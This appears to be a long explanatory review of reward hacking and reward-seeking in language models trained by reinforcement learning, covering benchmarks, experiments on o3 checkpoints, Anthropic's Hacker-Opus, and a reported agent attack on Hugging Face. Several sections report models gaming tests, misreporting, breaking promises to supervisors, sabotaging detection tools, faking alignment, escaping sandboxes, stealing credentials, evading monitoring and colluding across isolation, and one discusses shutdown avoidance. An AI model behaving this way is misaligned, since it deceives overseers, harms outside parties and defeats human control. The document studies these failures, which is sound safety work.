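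Real reward models seem to have light-tailed errors, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score unusually highly. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These tests examined the total reward, so it is reasonable but not certain to infer that the error is light-tailed, and neither model is recent.

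The theorem shows that such policies exist, but RL may not find them, because it reinforces only answers that the model samples in training. The extreme case is also impossible when the reward has a fixed maximum, as the right-or-wrong rewards of RLVR do. But a fixed maximum does not guarantee good results. In the four-answer example, no reward exceeds 1, yet D still takes over because the grader's error is tied to a particular answer and so is not independent of worth. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of worth either.

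### Flattery and goblins

People's approval is itself an imperfect measure, because people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with or praise them. If $f$ in the covariance formula is the amount of flattery, even a slight preference for flattering answers makes flattery increase as the penalty weakens. *CriticHack* (2026) cites work by Shapira and colleagues (2026) that uses a closed formula to explain why RLHF amplifies sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They confirmed the predicted direction using best-of-n selection.

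In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users before the release had produced favourable results. If users like being flattered, a trial that measures whether they like the model is unlikely to reveal the problem.

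A year later, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a summary published by MIRI, recounts OpenAI's explanation of April 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained on that reward learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their outputs to fine-tune other models. This fine-tuning, a form of likelihood training, spread a habit that a flawed reward had created. Nobody had to intend this, and the harm was slight, but developers could easily miss a less conspicuous habit that spread in the same way.

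### How often agents exploit their tests

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by a route the designers did not intend. A model has more opportunities to do this when it works as an agent, because it can run commands and edit files and may be able to reach the material that determines its score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took such routes when an honest solution was available. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. A program outside the agent's workspace checked the results, and fixed rules searched the record of each run for exploits such as reading stored answers, skipping required steps or altering the test. Thaman manually checked 50 of the runs that the rules had flagged and agreed with 94% of the labels.

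The exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table shows the rates for nine of the models on standard tasks and on harder versions that offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
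| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The comparison most relevant to RL is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, and trained R1-Zero by RL directly from the base model. R1-Zero had the higher exploit rate in all four kinds of task, and the 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero.

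However, the siblings differ in their whole post-training, so the gap does not isolate the effect of RL. R1-Zero also lacked the supervised examples of good behaviour that V3 received, which might explain part of the difference. Thaman therefore describes the result as an association. OpenAI's reasoning models, which had extensive RL, also all exploited the tasks more often than GPT-4o. But the Claude 4.5 models were trained with RL too, and they had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks. Heavy RL may raise the rate of exploits, but other parts of post-training can apparently keep it low.

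The samples are also small. Each model attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks. Thaman counts every step of an instance as its own observation, but steps within an instance are unlikely to be independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. V3's published rates for the four kinds of task, between 0.4% and 0.8%, are also hard to reconcile with these sample sizes. Each kind has ten instances of six steps, which gives 60 observations, and even if we add all 35 chains, a single exploit would produce a rate above 1%. The large gap between the sibling models is therefore more credible than the exact figures.

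Every model in the table had a higher exploit rate on harder tasks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on harder ones, so a shortcut saved more work on the harder ones. In chains of tasks, the rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first where the agent could not check its result before submitting it. In models that displayed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could miss the other 28%.

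### Do more capable models hack more?

A more capable model may be better at finding exploits, but it can also solve more tasks without them, so it is hard to predict whether it will exploit more or less often. Thaman's results include both kinds of case. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but o3 exploited 11.8% of the standard tasks, while Opus exploited none of them.

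Rogero collects other, conflicting results. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which gives models coding tests that no honest program can pass, also found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, which uses long programming projects, found that more capable models hacked less. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its software tasks. The benchmarks differ in whether an honest solution exists and how hard it is to find, which may explain some of the disagreement. A model that hacks less on tasks it can solve may still hack often on tasks it cannot. Rogero is more confident that the exploits have become more sophisticated.

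### Closing off the exploits

Developers can remove opportunities for reward hacking instead of relying on a model to decline them. Thaman compared the ordinary test environment with a hardened one that protected the files used for grading, limited what the agent could read, verified intermediate steps and rejected badly formed results. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the grading process and restricting file access were the two most effective measures.

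Thaman did not train any models in the hardened environment, so this result shows only that the models had fewer opportunities to hack the reward. Their dispositions may not have changed. Hardening a grader before training can also change what a model learns to do. If a better test suite gave D a reward of 0 in the four-answer example, average true worth at β = 0.1 would rise from 0.68 to 0.87. It would keep rising towards 0.9 as the penalty weakened, because the best answer would now get the grader's highest score. Unlike a stronger penalty, fixing the reward also removes a reason to stop training early.

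Asking a model to behave well appears much less dependable. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the model was told not to cheat, 70% when it was told not to reward hack, and 95% when it was asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended.

Developers can only harden a task against the exploits they know about. According to Rogero, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models improve, unless the tests improve with them. RL also reinforces exploits that succeed during training, and Anthropic has linked this to broader misbehaviour.

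### Why rare bad outputs survive training

RL maximises average reward, so a model can still give some harmful answers after training even if the grader recognises every one. Suppose one model receives a reward of 1 on 99% of its answers and −10 on the rest, while another receives 0.8 every time. The first model averages 0.89, so training by average reward favours it, although one in a hundred of its answers is terrible. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about safety training, where many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones.

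Training also slows down as bad answers become rare. Suppose a model gives either a good answer with a reward of 1 or a bad one with a reward of 0, and apply the average update from the section on how training moves probability, with a step size of 1. Let $p$ be the probability of the bad answer. When $p$ is small, $1/p$ grows by about 2 at each step:

- Reducing $p$ from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450 steps.
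- Reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 4,500 more.
- Reducing it from 0.01% to one in a million takes about 495,000 more.

RL directly lowers the probability of an answer only when the model produces it during training, so it can miss rare answers. A system that handles billions of requests would still give a one-in-a-million answer thousands of times.

One response is to optimise the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called conditional value at risk, the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the first model above scores −10 and the second 0.8, so the order reverses. The method begins with all the data, so that the model learns what good answers look like, and gradually concentrates on the prompts with the worst results. The paper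 tests it by training GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models, to continue hostile film reviews and toxic comments in a positive or harmless way. It reports better results than ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative prompts. But a method that relies on the model producing bad outputs still has less to learn from as they become rare.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with RePULSe, which trains a second model to find the bad outputs. The second model learns to sample from a distribution that favours answers with low reward that the main model might still give:

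$$\sigma(y) \propto \pi_\theta(y)\,e^{-\kappa r(y)}$$

$\kappa$ sets how strongly the search favours low reward. The main model trains on its own samples by ordinary RL, and a second term in its loss lowers the probability of the outputs the second model produces. Zhao and colleagues fit the second model by forward KL so that it covers as many kinds of bad output as possible. The search changes as the main model changes.

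The first test of RePULSe used a task small enough to calculate exactly how likely the model was to produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. A small GPT-2 model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, and the test measured the total probability of all completions containing a listed word. REINFORCE and PPO lowered this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a far lower probability than either, with nearly the same average reward.

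RePULSe was then tested by training models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad answers. It gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very low-scoring outputs, even though it made half as many updates to the main model to compensate for its extra sampling. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated prompts, although that test used only ten prompts.

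RePULSe had an advantage only when ordinary RL had almost finished improving the model. With weaker KL penalties, where training took longer, ordinary RL with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. These experiments don't show whether the method would work on a large model whose bad outputs are already very rare, since the second model might find too few examples to learn from. The method also creates a model trained to produce harmful text, which developers would need to keep secure.

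RePULSe relies on the reward to identify bad outputs, and in the two larger experiments Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to train the models and to count their failures. In the four-answer example with $\kappa = 5$, the worthless answer D has the highest reward, so the search would return it only about 3 times in 10,000, while returning the mediocre answer A about 90% of the time. Training would then mostly penalise A and almost entirely miss D.

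## Does training on reward make a model pursue reward?

When training rewards a model for editing the tests that grade its code, the model may acquire only a habit, much like adding comments to its code. Alternatively, it may learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that belief, which is called reward-seeking. If both kinds of model became convinced that editing tests no longer earned reward, the model with the habit would keep editing them, while the reward-seeking model would look for something that did earn reward.

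Training makes rewarded behaviours more likely, but this doesn't establish that the trained model itself aims at reward, which needs separate evidence.

### Selection by reward does not settle what a model aims at

In the policy gradient, the reward only scales the change to the parameters. The formula doesn't require the model to receive the reward as an input or to represent it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations the update favours, and that an agent need not adopt reward as its goal.

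In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it still has no obvious reason to press it, because training has never reinforced plans for getting reward. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

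Turner uses evolution to answer the usual objection that training should produce models that want reward because it selects models that get high reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people don't aim to do this. Selection for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects will do as well in training as one that seeks reward.

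Turner defines a reward optimiser strictly, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A model that hard-codes the expected outputs of a test suite might not qualify, because it may treat passing the tests as the task.

Turner limited the argument to algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, and acknowledged not having analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is important because a language model, unlike the robot, has read about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. It can therefore reason about the grader early in training. If it does so in a high-scoring answer, the update reinforces that reasoning along with the rest of the answer. Turner has accepted this point and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but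 still does not expect ordinary RL to produce a model that tampers with its reward signal for its own sake.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking anyway

A model trained on many kinds of task could learn separate habits for each, or it could learn one general rule, which is to find out what is being graded and do it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that training may favour the general rule because it is simple and applies to every task. Training reinforces a habit that helps with one kind of task only on that kind, but it can reinforce the general rule on all of them. Turner had also noted that a broad range of tasks could strengthen reward-seeking in this way, but added that the same training selects just as strongly for models that simply do the rewarded activities.

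Doing what the designers intended is also a single rule that applies everywhere. While the grader is accurate, a model that follows this rule gets as much reward as a reward-seeker. Their rewards differ when the grader makes a mistake. In the four-answer example, a model that follows the designers' intent gives C and gets 0.9, while a reward-seeker that has learned the grader's weakness gives D and gets 1.0. Each error of this kind in the training environments gives reward-seeking an advantage.

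Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, compares reward-seeking with scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a long-term goal later. A schemer has to keep reasoning that good behaviour serves its hidden goal. This extra reasoning isn't needed to earn reward, so it may fade during training and leave a model that simply seeks to score well. But Redwood Research stresses that such models are far from certain to arise, because a mix of ordinary habits could earn just as much reward.

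Reward is also only one of several things a model could seek for the same reasons. Redwood Research uses the name fitness-seekers for the whole family and describes three idealised kinds:

- A model may seek reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
- It may seek the reward that follows each individual action. If the only reward comes at the end of an answer, this produces the same behaviour as seeking reward on the episode.
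- It may seek influence in deployment, which means being the version that the developer puts to work. A model of this kind would give up reward now in order to stay in use.

Developers could distinguish some of these motives with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about the current episode should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even though doing so reveals that it pursues reward. A model that seeks influence should decline, because accepting could stop the developer from deploying it. The test works only if the model believes the offer. Training against models that accept could make matters worse, because it might leave reward-seekers that have learned to distrust such offers or influence-seekers that are harder to detect.

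Redwood Research also expects a model that seeks only its own current reward to report misconduct by another copy of itself, because it would gain nothing by hiding the misconduct. That would make it a more useful monitor than a schemer, at least until the misconduct became too subtle for developers to confirm. These predictions are theoretical and concern pure cases, whereas a real model would probably have mixed motives. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the behaviour of current models as "apparent-success-seeking". This behaviour could arise from a general habit of making work look finished, without any reasoning about a grader.

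### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

If the grader rewards what the designers want, a model behaves the same whether or not it is reward-seeking, so ordinary observation cannot show which it is. Reading the model's reasoning sometimes helps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model reasoned about this and answered 4. But a model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

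Another problem with stating the grader's preference in the prompt is that a capable model may recognise the test. When one model had to choose between a user's preference and a grader's, it reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to the user.

The main paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, presents a way around this. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and then measured how its behaviour changed:

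1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one way of writing code and another party prefers the opposite. The documents described only these preferences and never how AI models behave, since a model might simply imitate the behaviour.
2. The researchers trained one copy of the model to predict these documents. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
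3. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used the first way of writing code.

If $f$ is a coding style, $G$ the grader, $D$ the other party and $R$ the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is:

$$\text{gap} = R(G \text{ prefers } f,\ D \text{ prefers not-}f) - R(G \text{ prefers not-}f,\ D \text{ prefers } f)$$

Three imaginary models show how to read it.

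| What the model does | Rate of $f$ when the grader prefers it | Rate of $f$ when the other party prefers it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Always follows the other party | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Keeps its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The opposing party is necessary because a model can apply its beliefs about one party to another. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might follow a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Giving the two parties opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

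### What happened to o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in a training run. The run used RL to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They began with three choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and these three against one another, which required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

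Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over each of the three other parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed much less. The increase in the grader's lead was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding job only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

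| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing completion was rewarded | Broke the promise, believing honesty was rewarded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance cannot explain the difference between the checkpoints. The model's belief that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

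The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at about the same rate before it read the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership preferred completion. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint could therefore behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

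### Controls and limits

To check that their method did not find reward-seeking in every model, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models with known aims. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its aim less thoroughly, and the original model already favoured the grader.

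They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks where the models could cheat by editing the tests. When the choice was between two ways of building a list, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than that one exploit. The larger increase in gpt-oss also matched Redwood Research's impression that it had taken to cheating more strongly than Kimi.

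The controls that compare other parties, such as users and leadership, don't rule out the possibility that the grader gap grows because the model remembers the documents better. Suppose a model always follows the grader when it remembers the documents, and has no preference between users and leadership. If it remembers the documents 30% of the time early in training and 80% later, the grader gap rises from 30 to 80 points while the gap between users and leadership stays at zero. This would look like growing reward-seeking, even though only the model's memory had changed. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility and several others separately, and concluded that none adequately explained the increase.

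Differences between checkpoints are more trustworthy than the size of any one gap. If the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users, that will distort every gap, but it should not make the gap grow during training. A gap near zero is hard to interpret, because the model may not seek reward or may have failed to recall the documents. The researchers did not broadly check whether the fine-tuning changed the models in other ways.

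The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single RL run, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates of promise-breaking are not estimates for the o3 that OpenAI released. There is related evidence from other models. OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight and evaluation increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from those that are harder. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model used information about the grader to earn reward, but not that reward was its overriding goal.

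### When learned cheating spreads to other misconduct

Reward hacking can also change a model in ways that have little to do with seeking reward. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary, describes an experiment that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on real coding environments that Anthropic used. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with people who had harmful aims, and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misaligned behaviour.

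The information about cheating may have been important because RL cannot reinforce cheating that a model never tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to produce cheating in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for exploits.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair their model with ordinary RLHF safety training on chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chat could have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the model from cheating. Removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help. When cheating worked only about half the time, the wider misconduct was roughly half as bad.

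The coding environments did not reward writing a poor detection tool or helping a malicious user, so the spread of misconduct looks more like a change in the model's general character than like reward-seeking. The model had learned to do one thing it associated with wrongdoing, and it then did others.

### Inoculation prompting

If this explanation is right, changing how the model interprets cheating should change what else it learns. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, and tried five versions of the instructions. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, instructions that permitted cheating greatly reduced the wider misconduct, while strict warnings greatly increased it. A model that cheats despite a warning learns to disobey,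 but it doesn't learn this when its instructions allow cheating.

The result supports Turner's distinction between reward as a selector and reward as a goal. The models could earn reward by the same kind of cheating under every version of the instructions, yet they learned different things from it, so the reward alone did not determine what kind of model training produced.

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting when training Claude, as a backstop against cheating that its researchers fail to notice. However, the method does not stop the cheating itself, and it may sometimes only hide the wider misconduct. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) that common remedies can leave misconduct that reappears in particular contexts. A test without those contexts would miss it.

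Critics also see limits to giving a model permission to cheat. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that a developer cannot simply tell a model that cheating is fine on tasks where the result matters. A member of OpenAI's red team, which looks for ways to make models fail, replied that people should be able to check such results by other means, and that a cheating model would at least be unlikely to be malicious. The commentary argues that many crucial results are hard to check, especially if the model is good at fooling the checkers. Permission to cheat also does not prevent harmful behaviour that has other causes.

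### Anthropic's deliberately trained reward-seeker

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment on what happens when a developer does too little to prevent cheating. Its researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew it could exploit. They considered this a plausible imitation of a real training run in which nobody had seriously tried to find and fix the flaws.

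The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, committed serious misconduct when this could help it score well. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside organisations to get the answers. In one simulation, it did so even after describing the outside systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and get around safety monitoring. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

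When there was no clear grader, or no way to earn a high score through misconduct, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. This behavior is close to what Redwood Research predicted for a model that seeks reward on the episode. By contrast, the model MacDiarmid and colleagues trained sabotaged research without any obvious reward for doing so. The two experiments used different starting models and environments, so comparing them does not show what caused the difference.

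Hacker-Opus comes closer to Turner's strict definition of a reward optimiser than a model that only hard-codes test results. An earlier Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), gradually led a model towards changing its own reward function, which the model did in well under 1% of trials. But Turner's definition requires a reliable preference for reward over finishing the task, and willingness to tamper is weaker evidence than that. Researchers also chose Hacker-Opus's training environments for their flaws, so the result does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

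Finding no misconduct when there is no grader is only partly reassuring, because models increasingly work on tasks that resemble their training environments, with tests to pass and results to submit, and may believe a grader is present when none is. Standard alignment tests gave little sign that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. Redwood Research had expected reward-seekers to be noticeable at first, but this result suggests that developers will notice them only if their tests include both an apparent grader and a tempting way to cheat.

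### The Hugging Face incident

A real attack made these experiments more urgent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's independent investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

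We would expect reward-seeking agents to take an interest in the scorer. Anthropic tested the connection by simulating several recent incidents, including this one. Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised attacks in every simulation, while the checkpoint from which its training began never did. Since both faced the same simulations, something Hacker-Opus learned during training must have contributed to the attacks. Anthropic tentatively concludes that reward hacking during training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents.

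This shows that such training can produce similar behavior, but not that it caused the attack on Hugging Face. Hacker-Opus and the OpenAI agents had different developers and training. Comparing Hacker-Opus with the model it started from also does not fully separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of further RL. A model trained for just as long on environments without exploitable flaws would be a better comparison.

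Another reason for caution is Anthropic's investigation of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The assessment describes two recurring problems: recklessness in pursuit of a task and a tendency to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. The researchers looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the models' training and found no single root cause. The reasoning appeared in some RL transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, and adding more alignment environments to RL reduced it.

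The models in those cases kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given. Solving the exercises was also the way to score well, so we cannot tell from the models' actions whether they were pursuing the task or the reward. In the Hugging Face case, the apparent interest in the scorer suggests pursuit of the reward more than the task, but an agent might also study the scorer to find out what the task requires.

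Investigators can be wrong about a model's motives when they rely on its written reasoning. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed, as their reasoning repeatedly stated, that the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. When researchers edited the record of the most serious incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but usually continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A similar experiment that changed what the OpenAI agents believed about the scorer would test more directly whether they were seeking reward.

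## Is a predictor safer than a reward maximiser?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and their actions could affect their score. But when a language model only learns to predict text, the next token of the training text stays the same whatever probability the model gives it, so training cannot strengthen an output because of what the output caused. In RL, the model's outputs influence what happens next. If an early action makes a later reward easier to get, training makes that action more likely, along with the rest of the successful attempt. Some researchers conclude that prediction is a safer foundation for very capable AI than reward.

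### The case for prediction

The essay *Simulators* (Janus, 2022) describes language models as systems that can continue the text of a saint or a swindler without sharing the aims of either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar idea into a plan for using powerful models. It compares pretraining to predicting the output of a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into text in a data set. A prompt then works as an observation. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and asks for the results a year later, the model has to estimate what the researcher did in between. A user could get valuable work from such a model even though it had no goal of its own.

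The plan requires a myopic predictor, one that makes each output the best available prediction and never chooses early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. It would not take over the world's computers to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would. But likelihood training does not guarantee myopia. Hubinger and colleagues say a good text predictor might turn out to be a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power, among other things. They expect developers to be more likely to succeed in training a plain predictor than a model with most other goals, because the prediction objective is so simple. This is a conjecture about what networks learn, and high accuracy on ordinary text would not show whether it is true.

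*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would answer questions with probabilities that reflect uncertainty about those theories. Scientists could use it in research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Predictions can still change the world when people read them, as an election forecast might, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to that solution.

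Scientist AI is a research plan, and no one has tested its safety claims on a working system. The guardrail could also have the same problem as best-of-n. If an agent keeps proposing actions until one passes, it selects for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. The proposal also doesn't defend today's base models, which learn to imitate human text. Bengio and colleagues consider imitation dangerous too, because a system with ordinary human instincts for self-preservation could be a serious threat if it had superhuman abilities and ran as many copies. They want a system that explains human behaviour instead of copying it.

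### Why optimal policies tend to keep their options open

The argument that a predictor is safer also depends on what is wrong with maximising reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. Turner later argued that reward need not become an agent's goal.

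The theorems concern Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and the chance of each move depends only on the current state and action. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, so that a reward one step later is worth $\gamma$ times as much. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as:

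$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest discounted reward an agent could collect from $s$ if its goal were $R$, and the average is over many possible goals. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, and rescales the rest. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

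A counting argument links power to optimal behaviour. Suppose an agent can accept a permanent shutdown or settle in any of three other states, and only its long-run average reward matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so avoiding it is optimal in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads only to a "game over" state, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones that look nothing like the game's own score.

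The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe which one it is in.
- The policy is exactly optimal for its reward function.
- The environment is symmetrical enough for one set of options to contain a copy of another.
- In the most widely applicable version, only average reward over an unlimited future counts ($\gamma = 1$).
- "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements, with each one counted equally.

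The last assumption matters a lot for real systems, because designers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also show that the most powerful option is not always the best one. In their example, one route keeps three final states available and the other keeps two of those three. The first route has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

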